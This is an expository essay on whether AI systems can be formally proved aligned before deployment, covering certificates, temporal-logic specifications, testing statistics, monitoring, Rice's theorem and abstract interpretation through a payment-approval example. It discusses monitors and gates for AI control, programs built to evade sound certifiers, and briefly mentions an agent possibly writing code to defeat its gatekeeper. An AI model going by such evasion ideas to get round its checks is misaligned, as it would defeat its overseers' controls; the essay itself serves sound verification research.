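# Can an AI System Be Proved Aligned Before It Is Deployed? The Strength and Limits of Static Verification

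## What a certificate issued before deployment claims

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer system will behave. Static verification does this before the system runs. A program reads the system's code, or the weights of a neural network, and tries to prove that the system will always follow a written rule. Engineers already write such rules for robot controllers, drones and medical devices. Some AI safety researchers hope to do the same for AI systems in general, and so prove before deployment that a system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend and in line with the values they want it to have.

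In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. They compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Whether a proof can make an AI system similarly reliable depends on exactly what it proves.

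Four things go into the proof. The system is whatever will run, which for a modern AI product means the trained network and the ordinary software around it. The specification is a statement in a formal language of what the system must always or never do. The environment model is a mathematical description of everything outside the system on which the proof relies, such as users, databases and other machines. Writers on guaranteed safe AI call it a world model. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given system satisfies a given specification. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate, which consists of a positive verdict and a proof that other people can check.

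Checking the system against the specification is different from checking the specification against what people want. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, uses the standard engineering terms, calling the first verification ("did I build the system right?") and the second validation ("did I build the right system?"). Its definition of verification includes qualitative justifications as well as guarantees, whereas in formal methods the word means a proof.

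### The claim as a formula

A proof about behaviour must represent behaviour as a mathematical object. The usual representation comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985). *Defining Liveness* treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, each of which results from the previous one by a single indivisible action. If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever. A property is the set of acceptable sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in that set.

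Alpern and Schneider's program has no separate surroundings. With an environment model added, the claim of a certificate becomes:

∀E ∈ M, ∀r ∈ Runs(S, E): r ⊨ φ

S is the system, φ (phi) is the specification, and M is the environment model, treated here as the set of environments it allows. E is any environment in M, Runs(S, E) is the set of runs that can occur when S operates in E, and r is any one of those runs. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "belonging to", and ⊨ means "satisfies". The certificate therefore claims that every run of the system, in every environment the model allows, satisfies the specification.

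The claim is strong because it applies to every run in every permitted environment, with no averages or probabilities. A single bad run in one of those environments makes it false, however unlikely that run is. The formula implies nothing about environments outside M. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker certificates, such as a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation.

### An assistant that can send payments

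Suppose a company installs an assistant built around a language model. It reads invoices and emails, answers questions about them, and can send money from the company's account. The company's one rule is that the assistant must never send a payment above 1,000 pounds unless the log already contains an approval for that payment.

Engineers would write this rule in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with a few extra symbols for time:

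For every payment x: G ( (sent(x) ∧ amount(x) > 1000) → P approved(x) )

Here x stands for a single payment order. The expression sent(x) is true at the step where the assistant sends that payment, amount(x) is its size in pounds, and approved(x) is true at the step where an approval of that payment enters the log. The sign ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". G means "at every step of the run", and P means "at some earlier step". The whole formula means that whenever the assistant sends a payment of more than 1,000 pounds, an approval for that payment entered the log at some earlier step.

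Writing the rule as a formula settles some questions that the English left open. A payment of exactly 1,000 pounds needs no approval. Each approval covers only one payment, whereas a looser formula might have let the first approval of the year authorize every later payment. The approval must also be logged strictly before the payment, so one logged at the same instant is too late.

In one run, an invoice for 4,000 pounds arrives, the finance manager approves it, the log records the approval, and the assistant pays. This run satisfies the formula. In another run, the assistant pays first and the manager approves the invoice an hour later. This run violates the formula, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. In a third run, the assistant never pays anyone, and the formula holds throughout.

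How could anybody prove such a thing for all runs, when there are infinitely many? Suppose that all payments have to pass through one small piece of ordinary code, a gate. The gate receives a payment order and compares the amount with 1,000. If the amount is no larger, the gate sends the payment. If it is larger, the gate looks for an approval of that order in the log, sends the payment if it finds one, and otherwise refuses. There are only two routes through this code that end in a payment. On one of them the amount is at most 1,000, so the rule demands nothing. On the other an approval is already in the log. Two cases cover every amount, every supplier and every date, and nobody had to run the assistant to find this out. (The argument does lean on the environment model at one point, since it takes for granted that an entry in the log got there because someone approved the payment.)

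This small argument uses a general method, which is to prove an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* split the proof into showing that the condition holds in every initial state and showing that no step from a reachable state can break it. The payment rule fits this form if the state includes a list of the payments approved so far. The condition is then that any large payment the assistant is sending is on the list. It holds at the start, when the assistant has sent nothing, and the gate preserves it at each later step.

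### Safety properties and liveness properties

The payment rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, which informally means that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider define it precisely: every run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which every possible continuation violates it too. So each violation occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. Their examples include mutual exclusion, where two processes must never be in a critical section of code at the same time, and first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a later request while an earlier one is still waiting.

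A liveness property, by contrast, requires that some "good thing" happens in the end. Formally, every finite opening stretch must have at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so that it is never too late. Termination is the textbook case. For the assistant, the natural one is that every approved payment eventually goes out:

For every payment x: G ( approved(x) → F sent(x) )

F means "at this step or some later one". If an approved payment has been in the queue for a year, the run has still not violated the formula, because the assistant might send it tomorrow. Most companies would want a deadline instead. A deadline such as "within two days of approval" makes the requirement a safety property, because a breach is visible once the two days are over.

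Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense of a set of runs, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) explains that proving a safety property requires an invariant, while proving a liveness property requires a well-foundedness argument, which typically means finding a quantity that decreases as the program runs but cannot decrease for ever. For the queue of payments, this quantity could be the number of orders ahead of a given payment, provided that the assistant handles orders in turn and new ones join at the back.

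A useless system can therefore receive a certificate that covers only a safety property. An assistant that has crashed, or that refuses every order, satisfies the payment rule. Anyone who wants a useful assistant also has to specify what it should do.

The word "safety" can confuse newcomers because AI safety and formal methods use it differently. In AI safety it concerns harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use it in that wider sense, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. In formal methods, a safety property need not involve harm. For example, first-come-first-served is a safety property, though violating it usually causes no more than annoyance.

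### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every system that satisfies the specification. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and a program that certifies everything is complete.

A more realistic verifier for the payment rule might certify an assistant only if its code checks the amount and the log immediately before each instruction that sends money. This verifier is sound as long as the code has no other way to send money. It is incomplete because it would reject an assistant that follows the rule but correctly does the same check elsewhere in the program.

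Most incompleteness in practice similarly comes from a technique called over-approximation. The verifier replaces the exact behaviour of a component with a description that includes every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. For example, the proof about the gate did not need to predict which orders the language model inside the assistant would produce, because it held for any order at all.

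The drawback appears when the exact behaviour matters. An assistant with no gate, whose code caps each order at 1,500 pounds and then pays half, can never send more than 750 pounds, so it satisfies the rule. But a verifier that keeps track of the cap and treats the result of any division as "some number" has to allow for a payment of 5,000 pounds, so it withholds the certificate. This false alarm takes up the developer's time but lets no bad system through, which is why people who need guarantees will usually give up completeness before soundness. By Rice's theorem, no verifier that always stops with an answer can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs and any non-trivial question about what those programs compute.

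### What testing establishes instead

Developers of AI systems mostly rely on testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at what it does. A failed test shows a violation. Passed tests give statistical support, and there is a standard way to calculate how much.

Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of failure and that the trials are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the probability of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of none is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation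 of Critical Software*, list the same figure, and about 4,600 trials for 99% confidence. (They gloss 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly it means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most one time in 20.)

This is not very reassuring for a payment assistant. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a company that makes 1,000 large payments has a 63% chance of making at least one without approval. To support a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission could be no higher than one in a billion. A system that only just meets this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure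 would still take 114 years on average.

The conditions for using these figures may be a bigger problem than the number of trials. Ladkin and Littlewood list what must be true first. The software has to behave like a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Failure detection has to be perfect, so a tester who checks only that the money reached the right supplier, and never looks in the log, is not testing the payment rule. Future inputs also have to follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that this means identical, not merely similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, where it no longer performs its normal function. The operating records don't contain that combination because nobody did maintenance during normal use. If the new user's equipment occasionally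 produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input distributions differ in only one point.

An assistant that reads email is in a worse position, because some of the people who write to it may be trying to rob the company, and their messages do not come from last year's distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that deployment itself can change the inputs. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make a safety record from earlier miles weaker evidence.

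A proof that covers every run does not need an input distribution. It covers the run with the maintenance combination and the run with the fraudster's email, however often they occur, provided the environment model includes them. Static verification therefore replaces an assumption about how often things will happen with an assumption about which things can happen. For the payment gate, that looks like an excellent trade, because the model can allow every possible email.

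### Monitoring

Monitoring takes place while the system runs. *The Singapore Consensus* classes it under control, which the glossary defines as watching a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. A monitor for the payment rule would compare each outgoing payment with the log. It checks only the run that happens, so it cannot show in advance whether the system will follow the rule. If it only reports violations, the first report arrives after the money has been sent.

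A monitor also has access only to the part of the run that has happened so far. If it can observe the relevant events, it can catch any violation of a safety property, because every such violation becomes detectable after finitely many steps. But it can never catch a violation of a liveness property, because after any finite wait the required behavior could still occur later.

If the monitor can block a payment before it leaves, it serves the same function as the gate. Whether it counts as part of the system or as an outside control then depends on how one defines the system's boundary. *The Singapore Consensus* makes the same point about content filters. Including the monitor in the system has the advantage that the verifier can analyse it and the assistant together before either is deployed.

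### The premises of the guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical statement about a mathematical description of a system. It implies that "this assistant will not send large payments without approval" only when combined with several further premises.

1. The system analysed is the system that runs. The company installs the same code and the same network weights that the verifier examined, and the machine executes them as the analysis supposed.
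2. The verifier is sound. No mistake in the verifier, or in the program that checks its proofs, has let a false certificate through.
3. The environment model covers what will happen. Every way in which the users, the log and the bank really behave is among the ways that the model allows.
4. The specification says what is wanted. The formula about approvals captures what the company was worried about when it asked for the rule.
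5. Nothing relevant changes afterwards. Nobody retrains the network, rewrites the gate or moves the log in a way that the proof did not take into account.

If one of these is false, the certificate may still be mathematically correct, but the company can no longer rely on it.

All of this assumes that there is a certificate, which requires that a proof exists and that somebody has the resources to find it. A student could write the proof for a three-line gate by hand in an afternoon. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formal proofs are often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, and that traditional formal methods face further challenges when the program is an AI system.

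## Which properties of an AI system can be decided by an algorithm

Ideally, a developer could give any AI system and any specification to a verifier that always stops and gives the right verdict. A question is decidable if some algorithm can do this for every case of it. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable. This theorem is much narrower than the conclusion some writers on AI draw from it, that nobody can prove a powerful AI system safe.

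The starting point is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for all programs. Suppose that one could, and call it H. Then a programmer could write a program, G, that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. If H outputs yes, G loops forever, and if H outputs no, G stops. When G runs on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about G, so no such algorithm can exist.

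### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result beyond halting. He proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs, which is now known as Rice's theorem. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. One example is never outputting a number above 1,000. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and an algorithm can decide it by counting the lines. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

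Each program computes a partial function, which gives an output for every input on which the program finishes and is undefined for the rest. A semantic property is a set P of such functions, and a program has the property if its function belongs to P.

Suppose that an algorithm D decides P. Assume that the function that is undefined everywhere lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Since P is non-trivial, some program q computes a function that has P. Now take any program M, and write a program N that, on every input y, first runs M and then, if M halts, runs q on y. If M halts, N computes the same function as q, which has P. If M never halts, N never reaches q, so it computes the function that is undefined everywhere, which lacks P. Running D on the text of N would therefore tell us whether M halts. But no algorithm decides halting, so D cannot exist.

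This kind of argument is called a reduction, because it reduces a question known to be unanswerable in general to the question at hand.

### Deciding whether a program does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same reduction to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). They show that no function Harm(R, D) can decide whether every program R with input D will harm humans. Their proof defines a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary Turing machine (a simple abstract computer with unlimited memory) and harms people if that machine halts. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. They conclude that containment is also uncomputable, since it would require blocking programs when they are going to do harm and allowing them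 otherwise.

HaltHarm is not much like a product, however, because it does nothing if the machine inside it runs forever. This leaves open whether the difficulty also arises for systems that do ordinary work and finish it on time.

It doesn't. Take the company from the previous section, whose assistant must never send a payment above 1,000 pounds without an approval in the log. For any program M, a programmer can build the following payment agent, A(M). On day t:

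1. The agent runs M from the beginning for t steps.
2. If M has halted within those t steps, the agent sends 5,000 pounds to someone without approval.
3. If M has not halted, the agent pays the invoices that the finance manager has approved, and stops until the next day.

On day 1 the agent runs one step of M, on day 2 it runs two steps, and so on. It finishes its work every day, because t steps is always a finite amount. If M halts after 40,000 steps, the agent behaves perfectly for 39,999 days, which is more than a century, and makes its first forbidden payment on day 40,000. If M never halts, the agent never breaks the rule. So:

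A(M) satisfies the payment rule for ever ⇔ M never halts

An algorithm that could decide whether any given agent obeys the payment rule could also decide whether any given M halts, so no such algorithm exists. This is true even though the verifier can read all of the agent's code, including M. The reduction assumes that the agent can run for an unlimited number of days with as much memory as it needs, which no real machine can do.

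### What the theorem excludes

Rice's theorem rules out a single verifier that is right about every program. It does not imply that there is a particular system whose safety nobody can determine. For any single agent, one of two trivial programs gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe", although we may not know which. Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable, and a developer who wants a certificate usually wants it for one system.

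Engineers can still prove that a particular system meets its specification, as with the three-line gate that checks each payment against the log. They can use a verifier that rejects all unsafe systems and some safe ones. They can also build only systems that are easy to prove things about, and refuse to deploy any others. Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, but he also points out that Alfonseca and colleagues establish their result "only for arbitrary programs".

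Alfonseca and colleagues expected this objection. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but think it useless for a superintelligence (a machine much cleverer than any human). Its program would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any algorithm, and its input would be the state of the world. They therefore assume that it could simulate any Turing machine on any input.

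I don't think this assumption gets them to their conclusion. It does imply something about one fixed system: if an agent will run any code that people send it, with full access to harmful operations, then no algorithm can decide for each piece of code whether running it leads to harm. But a certificate does not need an answer for each input. It claims that no permitted input leads to a violation, and for this agent that claim is plainly false, since somebody could simply send it the harmful operation. If instead every payment has to go through the gate, the claim is true and easy to prove, even if the agent can carry out any computation whatsoever behind the gate. What matters for the proof is what the agent can do with its results. (Real harm is of course much harder to put behind a gate than payments are, because it isn't a single recognizable operation.)

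Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate their argument with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, all attempts to prove that about 40 particular five-state machines never halt had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

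### Finding violations and confirming compliance

No algorithm decides the payment rule, but if A(M) is going to break it, a search will eventually find the violation. The search simulates day 1, then day 2, and continues until an unapproved payment appears. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may run for ever on programs outside the set. The programs that violate a safety property like the payment rule form a confirmable set.

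Any procedure that never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe ones. If it eventually certified every safe agent, an engineer could run it alongside the search for violations. One of the two would eventually succeed on any agent, because every agent is either safe or unsafe, and this would decide the payment rule, which no algorithm can do. If the search for violations has found nothing after a million days, the agent may be safe, or its M may halt at step 1,000,001.

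Verifying a program can require solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a payment agent that checked one even number a day would do nothing forbidden for at least five million billion years. But nobody can currently prove that it never will.

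For any sound verifier V, we can also construct a safe program q that V fails to certify. The program q searches through all possible certificates for one by which V certifies q itself, and makes a forbidden payment if it finds one. (A standard construction lets a program contain a description of its own code.) If V ever certified q, then q would find the certificate and break the rule, so V would not be sound. Hence V never certifies q, the search never succeeds, and q is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple certifiers, whose code was between 64 and 409 characters long. Each evading program needed fewer than 950 characters beyond the certifier's own code. No certifier accepted the program built to evade it, and none of these programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

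The previous paragraph proves that q is safe by assuming that V is sound, a premise that V lacks. A stronger verifier with this premise could certify q, but the same method would then produce another safe program that it could not certify.

Requirements that something eventually happen are even harder to decide. The payment rule has the form "for every step t, no violation occurs at t", or ∀t. The requirement to pay every approved invoice has the form "for every invoice n, there is some step t at which the assistant pays it", or ∀n ∃t. As with any liveness property, observing the system for a finite time cannot refute this requirement. It cannot confirm this one either, because the next invoice might never be paid.

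Pérez-Acle proves that every method has this weakness, not only watching the program run. Put in terms of payments, the proof uses two assistants. Assistant B handles invoice number n by running the program M for n steps, and pays the invoice only if M has not halted by then, so it pays every invoice exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could confirm compliance in general could therefore confirm in general that programs never halt, which is impossible. Assistant C runs M before making any payment, and pays everything once M has halted. It fails to pay exactly when M never halts, so for the same reason no procedure can confirm failures in general.

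As with eventual payment, running a program can't always show whether it keeps a secret confidential. Suppose the program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Two reports that have matched so far may differ later, and a report that is shorter than the other may be incomplete only because the program is slow.

Pérez-Acle also shows that a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when some finite record of what the program does is enough to settle the matter and an algorithm can list the records that count. "Writes a test entry to the log on its first day" is such a rule. He recommends phrasing requirements this way where possible. This advice is good but limited, because most of the rules people want for AI systems are prohibitions.

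### Systems that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues draw a more constructive conclusion from Rice's theorem. They expanded the argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They assume that someone has already written down what people want as a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if the AI's output o is acceptable for input i and 0 otherwise. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

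Their informal proof resembles the argument about G and H. If a verifier V could decide alignment for every model, one could build a model M′ that contains V's code and runs it on M′'s own code. M′ produces an unacceptable output for at least one input if V returns "aligned", and only acceptable outputs if V returns "misaligned", so V is wrong in both cases.

Melo and colleagues then argue that developers should build aligned models from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. They begin with a finite set of components proved to have the property, and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Everything built from these in finitely many steps also has the property. This gives an infinite set of systems that are aligned by construction, and a computer can list them one by one. For example, if two programs can send money only through the payment gate, a program that runs one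 after the other can also send money only through the gate.

All of this depends on the operations preserving the property, and some natural operations don't. For example, two assistants that each spend at most 1,000 pounds a day can spend 2,000 pounds between them, so running them side by side can break a 1,000-pound daily limit.

The same paper's second proposal is to put the judge inside the system. After the model produces an output, the system runs J on it. If J accepts the output, it goes through. Otherwise, the system replaces it with a dummy output that J is known to accept, such as a refusal. The combined system is aligned for any model that halts, provided that J halts too. This generalizes the payment gate, and I think it is the most useful idea in the paper. It requires an extra computation for every output and may lead to many refusals. As Melo and colleagues say, the main difficulty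 is then writing J.

Agents complicate this because they run in loops. Even if the language model stops after each reply, the program around it may keep calling the model and never finish. Melo and colleagues therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, which a simple counter can enforce. Agents also complicate judging, because a judge that checks one reply at a time cannot enforce a daily spending limit unless its input includes the earlier payments.

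They also claim that making halting decidable makes other non-trivial properties decidable, especially alignment. Whether this is true depends on what has to halt. Suppose the system halts on every input and no input is longer than L bits. There are then fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ possible inputs. A verifier can run the system on each one, wait for it to stop, and apply J. This always gives the right answer eventually, so alignment is decidable for such systems.

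Without the limit on inputs, the claim is false, because knowing that a program halts on every input does not make its other properties decidable. The payment agent A(M) halts every day. It takes the date as input and outputs the day's payments, and a judge can easily check whether any of them lacks an approval. Yet no algorithm decides whether A(M) is safe on all dates, because there are infinitely many of them.

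The agent's safety becomes decidable if the date has a limit. If the agent stores the date in 32 bits and shuts down after the last date it can store, it can work for about 4.3 billion days, or nearly 12 million years. A verifier that recognizes how the agent works can run M for up to 4.3 billion steps, which might take an ordinary computer a few seconds or minutes. If M has not halted by then, the agent is safe for its entire working life. The counter that Melo and colleagues suggest also makes safety decidable, by limiting the whole run, so their engineering proposal is sounder than their general claim.

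They also suggest a less convincing way to guarantee halting, which is to give the system a utility function with a growing time penalty:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. A system that maximized U would therefore have a reason to stop. But this assumes that the trained system maximizes the function its designers intended, which is what Melo and colleagues set out to verify. A counter in ordinary code does not depend on that assumption.

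### How large finite is

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle every question about their behaviour is decidable. In practice, the number of cases can be ridiculous. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is:

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

There are far more possible prompts of 1,000 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, which contains about 10⁸⁰. Testing every prompt becomes impractical at much shorter lengths. At a million prompts per second, testing every three-token prompt would take about four years, and testing every four-token prompt would take about 200,000 years. Melo and colleagues would like to limit a system's run to about 2⁸⁰ steps. At one step per prompt, that would be enough to test every five-token prompt but not every six-token prompt.

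Memory poses a similar problem, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. Melo and colleagues give the example of one megabit, which is tiny by modern standards but allows 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰.

Even a clever verifier cannot always avoid going through the cases for arbitrary programs. Pérez-Acle considers whether a program does something forbidden within its first T steps. This is decidable, because the verifier can run the program for T steps and check. But no verifier that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. For any much faster verifier, there is a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, all within T steps. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against such programs, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole period was right every time. The other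 seven, including one that simulated half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

These programs are written to defeat the verifier. To see how common the difficulty is in other programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. So short random programs that misbehave tend to do so quickly. I don't find this very reassuring about AI systems, because Pérez-Acle says the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave, and an agent that writes code for a gatekeeper to approve may have reason to write programs that defeat it.

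### Gödel's theorem and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects the argument that AI systems avoid undecidability because they are finite. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a sufficiently general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", that is, always correctly, for every safe system, and with a manageable amount of computation. For systems that do not change, he argues that Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevent such certification if the possible inputs are unlimited. If the inputs are limited, he appeals to a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 and to the amount of computation required.

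Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, can neither prove nor refute some statements. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an AI system may be safe even though the chosen formal system cannot prove it. The payment agents show that this can happen. Suppose such a formal system proves only true statements. If it also proved the safety of every safe agent A(M), a computer could list all its proofs and eventually confirm that any given non-halting program never halts. No procedure can do this, so some agent A(M) must be safe without the formal system having a proof of it.

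This gap disappears for one fixed finite system. The claim "none of these 2ᴸ inputs leads to a forbidden payment" covers finitely many computations, so it can be proved or refuted in basic arithmetic by writing them all out. The proof might be far too long for anyone to write, but that practical limit is unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

Where the theorem does apply, Gumbau Mezquita says the developer must choose between a verifier that misses some safe systems and one that issues false certificates. Developers can choose the first, so the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Gumbau Mezquita also cites *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, in which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) argue from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. This may be true in the sense that no algorithm predicts what the AI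 does for every possible input, but a particular safety property of that AI may still have a proof.

By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, where a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run of M, from start to halt, on a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore confirm this for every program that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

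Trakhtenbrot's theorem covers structures that are each finite but have no limit on their size, much like the payment agent, whose work is finite every day but continues for an unlimited number of days. The theorem doesn't apply to a single fixed structure, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts this. His own corollary is that an exhaustive search can decide safety for any specific, fixed finite structure, but certifying safety "across all possible finite hardware configurations" is undecidable. He replies to Melo and colleagues that halting machines solve only the first of these problems.

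That seems right, but a company that installs one assistant on one computer has only the first problem. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI also needs the wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into another configuration. That concern is about how the system might change rather than about the system as it stands. His theorem shows that no general method can decide all statements about all finite sizes, but particular statements can have very short proofs. For example, the proof of the payment gate holds for a log of any length.

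His remaining argument is about how much computation verification takes. For a fixed finite system, he says, verification is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. He concludes that a verifier cannot be sound, complete and fast at once. (He also claims that some cases need exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE, but that standard, unproven assumption rules out only algorithms whose running time is bounded by a polynomial.) Results of this kind describe how the required computation grows as problems get larger. They do not determine how much is needed for any one system and specification.

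Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to find perfect play by searching them all. But anybody can prove that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because every move keeps it on the same colour. This proof covers every possible game. When there is a good invariant like this, the number of cases hardly matters, because nobody has to check them one at a time. Nobody has an invariant for playing well, though, and a lot of what people want from AI systems looks more like playing well than like staying on white squares.

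### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s, is the standard theory of over-approximation, and so of how a verifier can be sound without being complete. The verifier follows the program step by step and keeps a description of all the values possible at each point, often an interval such as "between 0 and 1,000".

Suppose a language model can propose a payment of any size, and the code around it replaces any amount above 1,000 pounds with 1,000. The analysis starts with the interval [0, ∞). The result is [1000, 1000] if the code replaces the amount and [0, 1000] if it doesn't, and merging these gives [0, 1000]. The assistant can therefore never pay more than 1,000 pounds, so it satisfies the payment rule. The analysis needed only a few operations to cover every payment the model might propose.

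The method is sound if each step of the analysis includes everything that the corresponding step of the program can do. Write γ(a) for the set of real values that a description a stands for, so that γ([0, 1000]) is the set of all amounts from 0 to 1,000. If f is an operation in the program and f♯ is the version that the analysis uses, the requirement is:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a))

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", so every result the real operation can produce must be among the results the analysis allows for. If this holds at every step, the analysis covers everything the program can do.

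Loops need an extra step, called widening, because the analysis might otherwise run forever. For a counter that starts at 0 and increases by one on each pass, the analysis would produce the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2], and so on. After a few passes, widening replaces the growing upper limit with infinity, giving [0, ∞). This ensures that the analysis stops, but it loses information.

Intervals also lose information in simpler ways. Suppose an order is between 0 and 5,000 pounds, and the code copies the amount into a variable called "deposit" and then pays the amount minus the deposit. The payment is always zero, but the analysis records only that both numbers lie in [0, 5000]. It therefore calculates that their difference lies in [−5000, 5000] and does not issue the certificate. More elaborate descriptions can record that the two numbers are equal, but they take longer to compute. Much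 of the skill in designing such a verifier is choosing descriptions just detailed enough for the programs and properties in question.

Some systems in everyday use are also incomplete by design. As Pérez-Acle notes, the verifier for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Proof-carrying code instead requires each program to come with a proof of its safety. The programmer has to find the proof, and the verifier only has to check it, which is easy.

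Verifiers differ in how many safe programs they reject. Pérez-Acle applied a very crude test to every model of a certain simple type with three to five states, accepting a model only if it did not contain the forbidden operation. The test accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful sound methods did much better in a different experiment, certifying 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with one to four instructions. These percentages may matter less to a developer than whether a rejected system can be rewritten in a form the verifier accepts.

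The payment agent A(M) can be redesigned so that a verifier can certify it. An interval analysis of the original agent will generally not determine whether M halts, so it has to allow for both possibilities. It therefore finds that the agent might send 5,000 pounds without approval, and does not certify it even when M in fact runs forever. Now suppose the programmer routes all of the agent's payments through the gate. If M halts, the agent will try to send the money, but the gate will find no approval in the log and block the payment. The verifier can certify this version immediately, without determining whether M halts.

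## What it costs to verify a neural network

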